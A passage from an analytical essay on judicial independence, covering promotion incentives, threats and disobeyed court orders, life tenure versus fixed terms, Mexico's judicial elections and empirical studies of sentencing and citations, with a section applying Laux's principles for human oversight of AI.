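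Salzberger and Fenn conclude that governments accepted honest disagreement and penalised only judges who seemed biased against them. That is plausible, but a judge who often reversed lower courts in favour of citizens may have thought those courts too deferential. The study can't separate this from bias, and 27 promotions is a small sample. It also measures how governments treated judges, not whether judges changed their rulings in the hope of promotion. Since the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, selection commissions have chosen the candidates and ministers have had only limited power to reject them.

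Black and Owens (2016), in *Courting the President*, looked at judges' behaviour instead. US circuit judges have both guarantees, but a few are realistic candidates for the Supreme Court. Black and Owens compared how these contenders voted during Supreme Court vacancies with how they voted at other times, and did the same for circuit judges with little prospect of promotion. During vacancies, the contenders voted more often in line with the president's likely views, and more often for the federal government when it was a party. The other judges did not shift in this way.

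This is fairly strong evidence that the prospect of promotion affects rulings, because it compares the same judges at different times. If presidents had merely shortlisted people who already agreed with them, the contenders' votes should not have changed when a seat became vacant. The result applies directly only to a small group of judges, most of whom never reached the Supreme Court. But promotion probably matters more in countries where judges join young and spend their careers moving up through the courts, such as Japan, whose courts Ramseyer and Rasmusen studied.

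### Threats and public attacks

Threats of violence affect judges without removing them from office or cutting their pay. In his year-end report for 2024, Chief Justice Roberts named violence, intimidation, disinformation and threats to defy judgments as dangers to the federal courts. He cited figures showing that threats against judges had more than tripled in a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roberts Touts Court Independence, Silent on Conflicts in Report*.

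The NYU Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026) examines these four dangers through interviews with 34 federal judges between October 2025 and July 2026. Thirty-two were active district or appellate judges, half of them nominated by Democrats and half by Republicans. Many of the judges interviewed had installed cameras or panic buttons, and some had trouble sleeping. Strangers had sent pizzas to judges' homes to show that they knew the address. They often used the name of Daniel Anderl, a federal judge's son whom a disgruntled lawyer had murdered at the family's home in 2020.

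One judge told researchers about considering a different ruling to avoid abuse that might endanger the judge's family. The judge agonised for nearly an hour before ruling as the law required, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). The article also reports that serious security incidents rose by 57% in the year to September 2025.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, interviewed 35 sitting and retired federal judges for a separate report. According to the summary in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, nearly every sitting judge said threats had not changed their rulings, though many wondered whether this would last. Their answers are encouraging but not conclusive, because a judge who had given way to a threat would be unlikely to admit it and might not realise it. The judge who hesitated for an hour is perhaps better evidence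 that the pressure is real.

Most of these threats appear to come from private individuals, so it would be unfair to treat them all as government pressure. But judges in the NYU and Berkeley study consistently said that public officials' personal attacks on judges had contributed to the increase. John Bates, a senior federal judge in Washington, said in May 2026 that he thought such criticism from the executive branch was meant to destroy trust in the judiciary (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Decries Executive Branch’s Personal Attacks on Judiciary*, 2026).

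The government also controls most of judges' physical protection. The US Marshals Service guards federal judges but reports to the attorney general (Michigan Public, 2025), whose department represents the government in court. The Brennan Center found that the administration had moved marshals from judicial security to immigration enforcement. But Congress increased spending on court security from $750 million in 2025 to $892 million in 2026. Threatening a judge is a federal crime, but *NYU’s Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026) notes that prosecutions are rare.

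Threats can also cost judges money. One judge paid for a safe room after someone published the judge's floor plans and more than 700 threatening calls came in. Other judges hire private guards, and some worry they might owe tax on any protection the government gives them. The Compensation Clause does not protect judges from these costs, because they do not reduce a judge's salary.

### Orders that officials do not obey

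A government can also leave a judge alone and ignore the ruling. In December 2025 Sunshine Sykes, a federal judge in California, rejected a policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official said the ruling was not binding, and the government continued to deny detainees around the country a chance of release.

Thanawala (2026) reports an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first 15 months in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. District judges found that the administration had violated orders in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Judges also recorded more than 250 failures to comply in individual immigration cases. By June 2026, the count for immigration detention was at least 740 cases, according to Just Security's *The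 “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2026). Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent president.

The White House replied that it obeyed lawful rulings and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, higher courts had allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. An appeals court blocked one of Sykes's later orders because she had probably exceeded her authority. These results suggest that some of the orders were too broad, but they do not excuse the violations, since a court order normally binds the parties until a court suspends or overturns it. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the lawsuits.

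Judges have few ways to enforce an order by themselves. They can hold a disobedient official in contempt of court, which can lead to fines or prison. But marshals would have to make any arrest, and they answer to the attorney general. The Justice Department normally prosecutes criminal contempt. If it refuses, the judge can appoint another lawyer to prosecute, but the president can pardon the person convicted. A judge can also impose civil fines that grow until the official complies. The president cannot pardon those, but the judge still depends on others to collect them.

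Judges have faced serious threats before and still seen their orders carried out. During the civil rights era, Southern judges who ordered desegregation received death threats, and some had their homes bombed. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge quoted by The New Republic, said the difference was that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy enforced the courts' rulings. In 1957 Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a school desegregation order that the state's governor was resisting. A court has no stronger force to call on when the federal government disobeys its orders.

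In March 2025 the government flew more than 100 Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador despite an order from James Boasberg, the judge whose impeachment Trump demanded that month. Boasberg began investigating whether officials had committed criminal contempt, and the government appealed to stop him. On 29 September 2026, more than 18 months after the flights, the appeals court was still considering whether he could continue, though most of its judges seemed inclined to let him, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026).

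## Life tenure, fixed terms and accountability

Secure tenure makes it hard to remove a judge for bad reasons, but also for good ones, such as incompetence or old age. Opponents of the American Constitution raised this objection in 1788, and it applies to anyone else given the same protection.

### Brutus and Hamilton

An opponent of the Constitution, writing as Brutus, warned that federal judges would feel independent of heaven itself. In *Brutus XV*, published in New York on 20 March 1788, he accepted that judges should hold office during good behaviour, "provided they were made properly responsible". He objected that the Constitution copied the tenure of English judges without the controls that went with it.

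In England a losing party could appeal to the House of Lords, but nobody could appeal from the Supreme Court. Parliament could respond to an unwelcome ruling by passing a new law to explain the old law, but Congress could not do this once the Court had interpreted the Constitution. Congress could remove judges only for serious crimes, not for incompetence. As Brutus had written that January in *Brutus XI*, judges would keep their places after "ever so many erroneous adjudications".

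Brutus also thought Americans had less need of secure tenure for judges than the English. He argued that a king, who rules for life and leaves the throne to his children, has a strong motive to enlarge his powers and to press judges for help, while American politicians would hold office only for a time. This argument is doubtful, since a president with four years to carry out a policy may be in more of a hurry than a king.

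More specifically, he predicted that judges would gradually enlarge the federal government's powers at the expense of the states, through lawsuits between private people that the public would barely notice. He preferred to let elected legislators decide what the Constitution meant, because voters could replace them.

Hamilton replied that May in *The Federalist 81*. He called the danger "a phantom", because courts had no force to support a seizure of power and judges would not risk impeachment by attempting one. Congress could not reverse a decided case, but it could set a new rule for future cases, and he claimed that Parliament could do no more. He also thought legislators who had passed an unconstitutional law would be unlikely to strike it down when they sat as judges.

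That last point is a good answer to Brutus's proposal. Hamilton was also right that courts depend on others to enforce their orders, as the recent violations of American court orders show. But this weakness does not answer Brutus's main fear, that judges would side with Congress against the states, because federal officials would willingly enforce such rulings.

Impeachment is also a weaker check than Hamilton claimed. The Senate has not removed a judge for rulings since it acquitted Chase, and if it began to, secure tenure would lose most of its value. To overturn the Court's interpretation of the Constitution, Congress needs a constitutional amendment or has to wait for the justices to change their minds. The Court took 19 years to start retreating from its 1920 decision that judges were exempt from income tax.

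Brutus's objection applies mainly to the highest court, because appeal courts can correct the decisions of lower ones.

Carrington and Cramton make a modern version of the objection in *Judicial Independence in Excess* (2009). They argue that independence suits judges who apply existing law but is less appropriate for people who make new law, because voters should be able to hold lawmakers to account. They think the Supreme Court now mostly makes law, partly because Congress has allowed the justices to choose nearly all their cases. They propose that experienced appeal judges pick a fixed number of cases each year that the justices must decide. Elsewhere they have proposed long fixed terms for justices.

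The distinction between applying law and making it is useful outside the courts too, although the two are hard to separate because any ruling on an unclear text does some of each. An official who writes an industry's rules has a weaker claim to a judge's tenure than one who decides whether a company has broken them.

### Five ways to limit time in office

| Design | Example | Who can end or extend the holder's time | What the holder may think about near the end |
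|---|---|---|---|
| Life tenure | US federal judges | Congress, by impeachment; otherwise the judge chooses when to leave | Who will appoint the successor |
| Retirement age | Judges in Hungary and Poland | The legislature, by changing the age; sometimes an official who grants extensions | The pension, and any extension |
| Long non-renewable term | Germany's Constitutional Court | The president, if the court itself authorises a dismissal; nobody can grant a second term | The next job |
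| Renewable term | Some American state supreme courts | Whoever controls reappointment | Pleasing whoever controls reappointment |
| Election | Mexico | Voters, and the legislators who set election dates | Popularity and party support, if the judge can stand again |

Life tenure gives judges the least to fear, but it offers no good way to deal with one who is no longer capable. In *The Federalist 79* Hamilton opposed any power to remove judges for inability. He argued that nobody knew how to measure mental faculties, so the power would mostly serve personal and party enmities. He made an exception for insanity, which he thought would disqualify a judge without any formal rule. But Congress had to use impeachment to remove John Pickering, a judge thought to be insane, in 1804.

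With a retirement age, nobody has to decide whether a particular judge is still fit to serve. New York made its senior judges leave at 60, and Hamilton objected that most people could still reason well beyond that age. He also thought it cruel to dismiss people who had no pension and were too old to start another career. James Kent, the head of New York's Court of Chancery, had to retire at 60 in 1823 and then wrote his *Commentaries on American Law*, one of the most influential American law books of the century. A higher limit would waste less talent, but a legislature can still lower it to remove particular judges, as Hungary and Poland did.

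Judges of Germany's Constitutional Court serve for 12 years, or until they turn 68 if that comes sooner, and cannot serve again. In December 2024 the German parliament wrote these rules into the constitution, so an ordinary majority can no longer change them.

The length of a fixed term also affects how many judges one government can choose. If terms last T years and vacancies come at regular intervals, a government that holds power for g years fills a share of the seats equal to

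g / T.

With 12-year terms, a government fills a third of the seats in four years and two-thirds in eight. To prevent one government from choosing a majority, terms must last more than twice as long as the government does. Some German chancellors have served for 16 years, which would require terms of more than 32 years. Germany instead elects each judge by a two-thirds vote in parliament, so the governing parties usually need support from the opposition.

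Renewable terms are the design that Hamilton attacked most directly, in *Federalist 78*, and Shepherd's findings on reappointment support him.

### Mexico's judicial elections

In 2024 Mexico's Congress approved a plan to replace appointed judges with elected ones. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the president who proposed it, was angry about rulings against some of his main policies, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections* (2025). On 1 June 2025 voters filled most federal judgeships. These included every seat on the Supreme Court and on a new tribunal for disciplining judges, according to International IDEA's *First judicial elections take place, but voter turnout is low* (2025). About 13% of eligible voters took part, compared with 61% in the general election a year earlier.

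Observers from the Organization of American States found that voters knew little about what they were voting for or who the thousands of candidates were. They advised other countries in the region not to copy the model, according to Newsday's *Election observers voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial elections* (2025). Many voters had received "cheat sheets" with recommended names. In a critical newspaper column, *La Suprema Corte de la 4T* (2026), Sánchez Cano writes that the names on these sheets matched the people who reached the Supreme Court. Low turnout makes this kind of organisation powerful, because if only 13% of the electorate votes, a party that can bring out 7% has a majority.

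A year later, specialists said that the government had stopped losing high-profile cases in the Supreme Court, including disputes over very large tax bills and frozen bank accounts (Vanguardia's *Sale 4T ‘ganona’ con sus jueces*, 2026). The court's president, Hugo Aguilar Ortiz, pointed instead to its productivity, reporting that 13,231 of 15,051 cases had been resolved in the first year (Mexico Solidarity Media's *Mexico’s Federal Judiciary Reports 88% of Cases Resolved in One Year*, 2026). José Ramón Cossío, a former justice, told Rodríguez (2026), in *A un año de elección judicial*, that the new judges had not yet earned legitimacy and could do so only through their judgments.

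Aguilar's figures do not show whether the new court favours the government, because a court that always agreed with the government could also work quickly. The specialists' observation is more relevant, but it is not a measurement. The government may have brought stronger cases than before, or the old court may have been unusually hostile to it. If the new court favours the government, fear of losing re-election is unlikely to be the reason, because Supreme Court justices serve one long term and normally cannot stand again. The selection of candidates is a more likely explanation. Lower federal judges have nine-year terms and can stand again, so they have more reason to think about voters. American research suggests that elected judges pass harsher sentences as an election approaches.

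In Mexico, electing judges has not stopped politicians from controlling how long judges serve. A reform that took effect on 3 June 2026 moved the country's next judicial election from 2027 to June 2028 to keep it apart from the midterm elections (Ruiz Rubio, *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028*, 2026). On 1 October, Mexico City's legislature voted 46 to 17 to postpone its own judicial election to the same month (Vanguardia, *Congreso de CDMX aprueba aplazar elección judicial hasta 2028*, 2026). Holding the votes separately is sensible, but the power to postpone an election also lets a legislature keep a friendly judge in office longer.

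### The next employer

A judge with a non-renewable term cannot be reappointed. But unless the term lasts until retirement, the judge will probably want another job afterwards, and those who could offer one, such as law firms, large companies or politicians, may have an interest in the court's decisions. In 1994 Roman Herzog went from president of Germany's Constitutional Court to president of the country. His move shows that politicians have attractive posts to offer, even if the prospect never affected his rulings.

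The earlier method of calculating the cost of an unwelcome ruling works here too. Suppose a judge will leave office with ten working years left and could earn 120 a year in ordinary legal practice. A company with a case before the court might later offer 320 a year, 200 more. If ruling against the company lowers the chance of that offer from 30% to 10%, the expected cost to the judge is 0.20 × 200 × 10 = 400, compared with 240 for a 30% chance of dismissal in the earlier example.

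One remedy is to bar former judges from working for anyone who recently had a case before them. If the company is willing to wait, a two-year bar reduces the expected cost only to 0.20 × 200 × 8 = 320. A ten-year bar removes it, but the company might still reward the judge through a friendly firm.

Pensions can also help. If the judge receives a pension of 200 a year but loses it on taking paid work, the company's offer is worth only 120 a year more than retirement, and the expected cost of the ruling falls to 240. A pension that the judge keeps after taking paid work would not lower the expected cost, because the job would still add just as much to the judge's income. But it would make the judge less desperate for work, which may matter more to some judges than the calculation suggests.

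Both remedies have drawbacks. The conditional pension could cost the public 2,000 for each judge over the ten years. A long bar on later employment makes recruitment harder, and Hamilton thought a temporary post alone would put off lawyers with good practices. A 46-year-old who accepted a 12-year term followed by a ten-year bar might be giving up private practice for good. A government could instead appoint people in their mid-fifties, so that the term takes them to retirement, but it would then miss younger candidates, which is a serious loss in a technical field that changes quickly.

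### Laux's six principles for overseeing AI

Judicial tenure protects a decision-maker whom others might corrupt. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the possibility that the decision-maker will fail. Human overseers of AI may lack the necessary skill, and they often trust a system's output too much or too little. They may also have bad incentives, such as an auditor's wish to be hired again. Laux derives six principles, intended mainly for public bodies, from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through regular elections.

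| Principle | What it means for overseers of AI |
|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence, ideally from experiments, that the overseers are competent and that their oversight works |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors, so that they do not come to depend on one developer |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together, to limit the effect of one person's bad motives or errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | Several oversight bodies with enough technical skill to check one another |
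| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints, appeals and perhaps legal liability when oversight fails |
| Transparency | Disclosure of how overseers work, how well they perform and whether they use AI themselves |

Most of these would fit a court reasonably well, since appeal courts already sit in panels and judges publish their reasons. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when Laux wrote, required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. He argues that if the aim is better judgment, there should be a third, because two people are almost always too few to gain from combining their views.

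Making overseers liable for their decisions would be a worse way to hold them accountable. A 2006 proposal in South Dakota, which Carrington and Cramton call "extreme", would have let people sue judges over decisions deemed incorrect. An overseer who could be sued for a wrong decision might choose whichever answer was least likely to lead to a lawsuit, and a large AI company can afford more lawsuits than most of its critics can.

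Periodical mandates and life tenure both address the hope of reappointment, although they seem to conflict directly. Hamilton worried that this hope would compromise judges, and thought periodical appointments "fatal" to their independence, "however regulated". The case for periodical mandates is that someone who may be incompetent or captured by industry should not stay indefinitely. Laux also wants rotation because developers may choose their own auditors. The developer is then the appointing power, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the developer. Rotation helps only if the auditor cannot expect to be chosen again soon. If the same developer can keep renewing the mandate, a time limit makes the problem worse.

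The remaining disagreement is about whether the greater risk is that governments will dismiss overseers for their decisions or that overseers who are no longer competent will keep their jobs. Laux's six principles do not include protection against dismissal, although the longer list by Sztompka from which he took them included independent courts. A government could follow all six and still dismiss an overseer who had blocked a favoured company's product. Life tenure would prevent that, but it would also protect an overseer who no longer understood the systems under review.

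A single long term could largely address both concerns. The overseer would serve for perhaps eight to 12 years and could not be reappointed, with protected pay and a limited bar on working for the companies concerned. Only a body independent of both the government and those companies could remove the overseer early, and only for proven misconduct or incapacity. At least three people would make each important decision and publish their reasons, and an appeal body could overturn the decision but not punish them. Laux acknowledges that rotation can leave auditors without the experience they need. Ending members' terms in different years would reduce this problem, because experienced members would always remain.

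The design would still leave some poor overseers in office for years. It also requires someone to decide when an overseer has become incapable, which Hamilton thought nobody could do fairly. Some of an AI overseer's work may be easier to assess than a judge's. An examiner could plant known faults in a system and count how many the overseer finds, whereas a disputed point of law has no agreed answer to test a judge against. But whoever set the tests could make them harder for an unwelcome overseer, so neither the government nor the developers should control them.

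## What studies have measured

Hamilton and Brutus argued about secure tenure without any measurements. Economists and political scientists have since measured things that should change when judges become more secure, such as share prices, citations to a court's decisions and the length of prison sentences, because nobody can directly observe whether a judge decided a case impartially. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others, since a judge can write excellent opinions and still give way to the government in the few cases it cares about.

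### Share prices and the Act of Settlement

Klerman and Mahoney looked at how London investors reacted as English judges gained secure tenure and higher pay. They reasoned that independent judges would make the government repay its debts and would decide commercial disputes fairly, both of which should make companies more valuable. For 1701 they had daily prices for four companies: the Bank of England, two East India companies and the Royal African Company. They averaged the returns of whichever shares traded each day and calculated the abnormal return, which is

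actual return − average daily return over 100 days before the event,

and then added this up over three days.

| Date | Event | Three-day abnormal return | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 1701 | The Commons add the tenure clause to the succession bill | +9.05% | Yes |
| 10 May 1701 | The king's supporters try to delete the clause | −8.65% | Yes |
| 14 March 1759 | The Commons take up a pay rise for judges | +0.74% | No |
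| 3 March 1761 | George III asks for judges' tenure to outlast the monarch | +0.83% | No |
| 8 March 1779 | The Commons take up a second pay rise | +1.34% | No |
| 12 June 1799 | The Commons take up a third pay rise | +0.33% | No |

These figures come from the table in the 2003 draft, whose text gives the May fall as 9.24%. Klerman and Mahoney reached the same conclusions in their 2005 article. Klerman (2005), in *Legal and Judicial Infrastructure and Economic Development*, put the gain from secure tenure at about 10%.

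The March rise of 9% over three days was large, about four times the three-day standard deviation before then. The average of the four shares had a standard deviation of about 1.3% a day, or 2.2% over three days. Part of the 9% comes from the method, which subtracts the shares' earlier average return. That average was negative because the shares had been drifting down for months, so subtracting it made the result bigger. The actual rise over the three days was about 8.25%.

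The effect on share prices may even be too large to be a believable response to the judges' clause. The clause would take effect only when Princess Anne died, which happened 13 years later. At the interest rate of the time, 5%, a benefit worth £1 in 13 years was worth 53p immediately (1 ÷ 1.05¹³). Klerman and Mahoney therefore infer that investors expected secure tenure to add about 17% to share values. But William's judges already held office during good behaviour, and the clause only stopped a later monarch from going back to tenure at pleasure. It is hard to see why that alone would raise the value of Bank of England shares by a sixth.

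Other news may have contributed. On 10 and 11 March the Commons also drafted clauses that required future monarchs to belong to the Church of England and to get Parliament's consent for foreign wars, and that barred people with royal offices or pensions from the Commons. Klerman and Mahoney accept that they cannot separate the effects of these clauses from the effect of secure tenure. They argue that these clauses should have pushed prices down, because William disliked them so much that he or the Lords might have rejected the whole bill and left the succession uncertain. But William had also opposed secure tenure for years, and investors worried about a war with France may have welcomed a limit on the king's power to start one.

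The May result is weaker. From 18 March Parliament was debating William's negotiations with France, and share prices swung much more than in the winter. If the normal daily movement had doubled by May, the fall would be just under two standard errors, which is borderline. Klerman and Mahoney repeated the test using the period from July 1701 as their baseline and got similar results, but that period was also fairly calm. The largest one-day fall, 5.79%, came on 9 May, the day before the vote. Word of the plan may have leaked, or investors may have been reacting to something else.

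The pay rises had little visible effect on share prices. Prices rose slightly with all three, as they did with the 1761 reform. If none of the four changes had mattered, the chance of prices rising all four times would have been 1 in 16. Klerman and Mahoney also compared London prices with those of the same companies' shares in Amsterdam, where news from London arrived about three days later. In this comparison, the 1779 pay rise seems to have lifted London shares by 7.79%. An extra £400 to £500 a year for a dozen judges can hardly have done that, so the result is better evidence of noise in the data than of an effect.

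Government debt fell slightly around two of the three pay rises. The falls were too small to mean much, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which a higher salary gives a judge more to lose if dismissed and so does not help the judge rule against the government. Klerman and Mahoney add that judges already had a fairly good reputation for refusing bribes, so higher pay could improve little.

Even if secure tenure caused all of the March rise, the share prices show only what investors expected from it, as Klerman himself points out. Finding out whether the investors were right requires looking at what judges did.

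### Citations and the quality of decisions

Murrell (2021), in *Did the Independence of Judges Reduce Legal Development in England, 1600–1800?*, concludes that secure tenure lowered the quality of English judges' work. He measured quality by how often later courts cited a court's decisions. In a system that relies on precedent, judges tend to cite decisions they find useful or persuasive.

Murrell collected nearly 400,000 citations to decisions that four courts made between 1600 and 1800. The four were the three common-law courts and the Court of Chancery. Because monarchs used both kinds of commission, he could compare courts whose judges had secure tenure with courts whose judges did not. In outline, he estimated

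citations to a court's decisions in a year = a × (chief judge has secure tenure) + b × (share of associate judges with secure tenure) + court effect + year effect + other factors.

The court effect accounts for some courts always attracting more citations than others. The year effect accounts for changes that affected every court at once, such as better reporting of cases. The other factors include judges' experience and a rough measure of how much important litigation each court could expect. With these accounted for, a and b should measure the effect of tenure.

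In the 2021 article, secure tenure for associate judges was associated with far fewer citations to a court, and secure tenure for chief judges with a smaller increase, so a court whose judges all had secure tenure received substantially fewer citations. In a 2017 draft, a court whose associate judges all had secure tenure received 288 fewer citations a year than one whose associates all served at pleasure, a difference of 89% of a standard deviation. The draft found no clear effect for chief judges, so the small benefit for them in the final article depends on how the effect was estimated and deserves less confidence than the loss for associates.

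Murrell checked whether the negative result held under other methods. He counted only citations by other courts, which had less reason to cite a decision out of habit. He also counted only citations made within 20 years of a decision, and then only those made after 1830. Because monarchs may have given secure tenure to better or worse judges, he also used differences in tenure that he could trace to a court's customs or to how often Parliament was sitting. The estimates for associate judges stayed negative in every test, though some became too imprecise to be statistically significant.

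Four courts is still a small sample. If a common-law court lost important business to Chancery at about the time its judges gained secure tenure, the resulting loss of citations could be mistaken for an effect of tenure. Murrell's measure of expected litigation, which relies on citations to recent statutes, would only partly account for this.

Murrell's explanation of the result is a conjecture. English judges came from a small and powerful legal profession, and for a judge who could lose office at any time, the profession's respect was the best protection against an angry king. Judges earned that respect through good legal work. Secure tenure removed this incentive, especially for associate judges, who had less standing of their own. Studies of modern American courts have usually found the opposite, that more secure judges do better work. Murrell suggests that this is because insecure American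 judges mostly have to please voters and politicians, who care less about the quality of a legal opinion than other lawyers do.

The American work Murrell cites includes two studies of state supreme court judges by Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod. They found that later courts cited judges' opinions more often when the judges had been under less time pressure, and that the quality of judges' work fell when they had to run for election. This suggests that working conditions matter and that campaigning takes time away from judging. Ash and MacLeod's work also gave Murrell a reason to think that pay might matter. Citations to the common-law courts partly recovered after 1761, when judges began to keep their posts after the monarch died, but Parliament had raised their salaries two years earlier. Murrell can't tell which change was responsible, because better-paid judges may have spent less effort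 on earning money elsewhere.

These findings don't show that English judges became less impartial, because citations mostly measure how useful a decision was to later lawyers. A judge who wrote brilliantly on contracts but always sided with the king in treason trials would score very well, because the treason trials would be a tiny part of the total. The ruling in *Godden v Hales* was probably legally sound, even though it came from a recently purged bench whose impartiality was in doubt. The Act of Settlement may have made the courts fairer in the few cases that mattered most to the Crown and made their other decisions less useful to later lawyers.

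### Prison sentences and the date of the next election

Sentencing is a better test of impartiality, because two people who commit the same crime should not get different sentences just because one is sentenced closer to an election. Most American states hold periodic elections for trial judges.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Pennsylvania's trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent, and rarely lose, so this ought to be one of the gentler forms of electoral pressure. They measured how far each judge was through the ten years on a scale from 0 to 1, and controlled for the official sentencing guidelines, the defendant's characteristics and whether there was a guilty plea. One version also controlled for each judge's fixed habits, which in effect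 compared judges with themselves at different times.

Sentences grew longer as the vote approached. Those given just before the vote were longer than those given at the start of the ten years by 24% to 37% of the median sentence, which was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon then estimated what sentence each defendant would have received from a judge who had just won a vote. The differences added up to between 1,818 and 2,705 extra years in prison, and the higher figure was 5.9% of all the prison time in the sample. They consider this a low estimate because even a newly elected judge may be thinking about the next vote.

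They attribute the result to what voters hear about. A released prisoner who commits another crime makes the news, but few people notice when a sentence is too long. A judge who wants to avoid trouble will therefore tend to sentence more harshly, whatever local voters would think if they knew all the facts.

Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data and found that sentences depended partly on how close an election was, but the pattern was different. Judges with a reputation for leniency became stricter before elections, while those with a reputation for strictness became more lenient. If so, some defendants received lighter sentences because an election was near, and the extra years that Huber and Gordon counted are the net of increases and decreases.

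A possible objection is that somebody other than the judge was responsible. District attorneys, who run prosecutions, also face elections in most places, and *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) found that more people went to prison in their election years. Berdejó and Yuchtman handled this objection unusually well in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2012). Their data on 265 Washington State judges from 1995 to 2006 included 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault. These judges run every four years, but if nobody has registered to oppose them by a deadline in late July, they are sure to keep their seats.

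Berdejó and Yuchtman found that sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, or nearly seven months on an average sentence of 67 months. Judges also exceeded the range in the sentencing guidelines 50% more often. The increase stopped when the judges' own cycle ended, not when other officials' cycles did. There was no such pattern among judges who were about to retire, for less serious crimes, or in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run at different times. It is hard to think of an explanation other than the election that fits all these findings.

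The results for retiring judges are the most relevant to tenure. These judges did the same work as their colleagues and heard similar cases, but they no longer needed anyone's approval to keep their jobs, and their sentences no longer varied with the electoral calendar. This is consistent with Shepherd's findings on judges in their last term and Black and Owens's findings on judges hoping for promotion.

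It is less certain how common electoral cycles in sentencing are. In *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, Dippel and Poyker (2019) applied the same method to more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states. They confirmed the cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three states in their sample where earlier researchers had already found them.

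| State | Length of term | Donors per judicial contest | Elections with a challenger | Longer sentences before elections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 10 years | 35 | 34% | Yes |
| North Carolina | 8 years | 34 | 38% | Yes |
| Washington | 4 years | 30 | 32% | Yes |
| Alabama | 6 years | 32 | 31% | Unclear |
| Tennessee | 8 years | No data | 37% | Unclear |
| Colorado | 6 years | No data | 27% | Unclear |
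| Georgia | 4 years | 26 | 13% | No |
| Minnesota | 6 years | 20 | 10% | No |
| Kentucky | 8 years | 6 | 33% | No |
| Virginia | 8 years | None | None | No |

(Pennsylvania's figure for challengers partly reflects the share of "no" votes, since most sitting judges there have no opponent.)

Dippel and Poyker think the difference comes from how competitive the elections are. The table broadly supports them, but Kentucky's judges faced a challenger as often as Washington's and still showed no pattern. Ten states are also too few to rule out other explanations. Whether judges can really lose also matters. *Electoral Connection in Court* reports that judges who did not change their sentencing after their districts had grown more conservative were re-elected less often.

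Virginia's judges need reappointment rather than re-election, and they nearly always get it. Their sentences did not get longer as reappointment approached. This is consistent with Shepherd's finding that reappointed judges favour the government, because she studied cases in which the government had a stake. Whoever decides on a judge's reappointment may not care much how long a robber spends in prison. Renewable terms might therefore do harm that does not show up in Virginia's ordinary criminal sentences.

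Defenders of judicial elections can reply that voters want longer sentences. Berdejó and Yuchtman cite surveys from 1972 to 2006 in which 83% of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough with criminals. The studies can't show which sentence was right in any particular case. But if the harsher sentence was right, judges should have imposed it in the first year of their terms as well as the last.

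### Formal rules and actual independence

Comparisons between countries cover many more legal systems than these studies, but they make it harder to tell cause from effect. Melton and Ginsburg's finding about selection and removal rules gives some support to secure tenure but none to a pay guarantee by itself. This lack of support is weak evidence against protecting pay, since a country may guarantee judges' pay in its constitution and then let inflation reduce its value.

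Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt compared judicial independence and economic growth in 57 countries, in a study that Klerman reviews. They scored formal independence on 12 points, including life tenure and appointment by professionals. They scored actual independence on eight, including how long judges really served, whether inflation had eroded their salaries and how often the laws on courts had changed. Growth was related to actual independence but not to formal independence.

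Much of what Feld and Voigt call actual independence is whether governments have honoured judges' tenure and pay. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against the two guarantees than it first appears. It suggests that a promise of tenure does little until a government has kept it for some time. However, they measured independence from 1960 to 2000 and growth from 1990 to 1998, so growth may have led to independent courts as easily as the reverse. Klerman points to China, whose economy grew very fast in the 1980s and 1990s with notoriously poor courts, and where businesses began to demand better ones only later.

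Another study he reviews, by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, found no connection between judicial independence and growth. But it measured independence by whether the highest judges had life tenure and whether their decisions counted as a source of law. The first measure leaves out every judge below the top court, and the second has little to do with independence.

Of the guarantees judges have, researchers know least about salary protection. The English pay rises changed how much judges earned but not whether anyone could cut their pay. The effect of salary protection is also hard to study in American federal courts, because every Article III judge has had the same protection since 1789, and the federal judges who lack it mostly hear different kinds of case.

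### Immigration judges in the United States

American immigration judges decide whether foreigners, including asylum seekers, may stay in the country. They are not Article III judges. The attorney general appoints them, and they work for the Justice Department, which also employs the officials who set much of the policy they apply. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed dozens of them, and the share of asylum claims that immigration judges granted fell sharply.

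It is tempting to read the fall as proof that frightened judges changed their decisions, but dismissals can lower the grant rate even if nobody is frightened. Suppose a court has 100 judges with equal caseloads. Sixty of them grant 30% of claims and 40 grant 60%, so the court as a whole grants 42%. The government then replaces 20 of the more generous judges with newcomers who grant 10%. If the other 80 judges carry on exactly as before, the court's rate falls to

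(60 × 30% + 20 × 60% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 32%.

If the actual rate is 22%, the change of personnel explains ten percentage points of the fall and something else explains the other ten. In that case, the judges who stayed must have gone from granting 37.5% of claims to 25%.

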